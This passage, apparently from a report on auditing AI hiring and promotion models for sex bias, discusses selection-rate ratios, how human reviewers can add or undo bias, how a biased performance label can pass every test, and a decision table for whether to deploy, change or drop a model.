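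Selection rates measured after deployment leave out people who never applied. If a firm's advertising or reputation discourages women from applying, those who still apply may be selected as often as men. Under the federal regulations, a smaller gap can therefore count as adverse impact when an employer has disproportionately discouraged a group from applying.

#### What a human reviewer adds or undoes

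Many firms have a recruiter check the model's choices, but how much this helps depends partly on which files the recruiter sees. If the model selects 280 men and 200 women, a recruiter who reviews only those 480 can't find the good candidates among the 800 women it rejected. To raise the ratio to 0.92, she would have to reject 63 of the men and none of the women, and rejecting those men because of their sex would itself be discrimination.

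A human reviewer can also undo a correction. Suppose the corrected model selects 250 men and 230 women, and the reviewer then rejects 10 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women, leaving 225 men and 184 women. The ratio of women to men selected falls from 0.92 to 0.82, and the gap in selection rates doubles to about 4 percentage points, which is hard to attribute to chance. The ban-the-box experiment suggests that human screeners can have biases at least this large.

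Reviewers are most useful when they can supply information the model lacks. A recruiter can notice that the software misread a job title, or ask an applicant about a career break. But she is unlikely to spot a proxy by reading one file, because the pattern appears only across many files. The model's written reasoning may not reveal it either, as Karvonen and Marks found.

Sharma, Hays and colleagues, and Wu and Xiao all tested models without a human reviewer, so their results can't show how a model and a reviewer would perform together. An employer can find out by recording the model's recommendation and the final decision separately, then calculating selection rates for both.

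### How a biased label can pass every test

All of these tests can miss a mistake in the label. Suppose a firm chooses 480 of its 2,000 staff for promotion, using a model that predicts next year's performance rating from earlier ratings. Managers underrate women's work each year by just enough that women's and men's ratings look the same. If their work were measured accurately, the best 480 would include 280 women and 200 men.

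A person's sex can't be inferred from the ratings, so it can't be inferred from the model's scores either. The model promotes 240 women and 240 men, a perfect ratio of 1. Changing an earlier rating moves the score by the amount the firm expects. No alternative model can have a smaller gap between women and men, and the results after deployment look just as good. Yet at least 40 women lose promotions to men whose work was worse.

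The firm can detect this only with evidence that doesn't depend on the managers' ratings, such as sales, error rates or work samples that assessors judge without knowing who produced them. If women do better work than men with the same score, the model is underrating women. Bartik and Nelson used similar reasoning about Black workers' job losses after bans on credit checks. But even measures that seem objective can be unfair, for instance if managers give men the best sales territories.

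### What the results mean for deployment

The tests are most useful in combination, because the right response depends on why a gap exists.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The gap is small enough to be chance in a large sample, rescoring finds no unjustified penalties, and independent evidence supports the label | Proceed, and repeat the tests on live decisions |
| The inputs reveal sex, but the model doesn't seem to use what they reveal | Proceed, and test again whenever the developer retrains the model |
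| Correcting for proxies shrinks the gap, or an equally accurate model has a smaller one | Change the model |
| Women do better work than men with the same score, or the label records decisions that were themselves unfair | Change the label |
| A large gap remains that the job doesn't justify, or the firm can't test the model or find a trustworthy label | Do not deploy |

In the interview example, the firm should reject the version that uses sex and change the one that only drops it. The corrected version is ready for use only if the label is also valid. If the firm stopped after dropping sex, it could truthfully say the gap had shrunk by a third, but it would still be using a model with a large gap that it knew how to reduce.

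Sharma suggests that some proxies can be adjusted instead of deleted, so that they reveal less about the group but keep some of their predictive value. A lender could cap the length of credit history, for example, so that very long histories no longer identify older borrowers. In census data, very low education was a proxy for one racial group, and deleting education made income predictions slightly less accurate. Most of the adjusted versions preserved more than half of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. The method limits only what each input reveals on its own, so the firm would still have to test the inputs in combination.

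If the label is wrong, the firm needs a better measure of the work. It then has to repeat the tests, because a new label can change which inputs act as proxies.

A firm that buys software to score applicants may be unable to retrain it, see its inputs or find out which groups applicants belong to. It can still change details in test applications and compare the scores, and it can require the developer to share its other test results as a condition of purchase. If the developer refuses, the firm has no good basis for letting the software reject people. It might still use the software to find promising candidates whom recruiters had overlooked, as long as a low score never counts against anyone.
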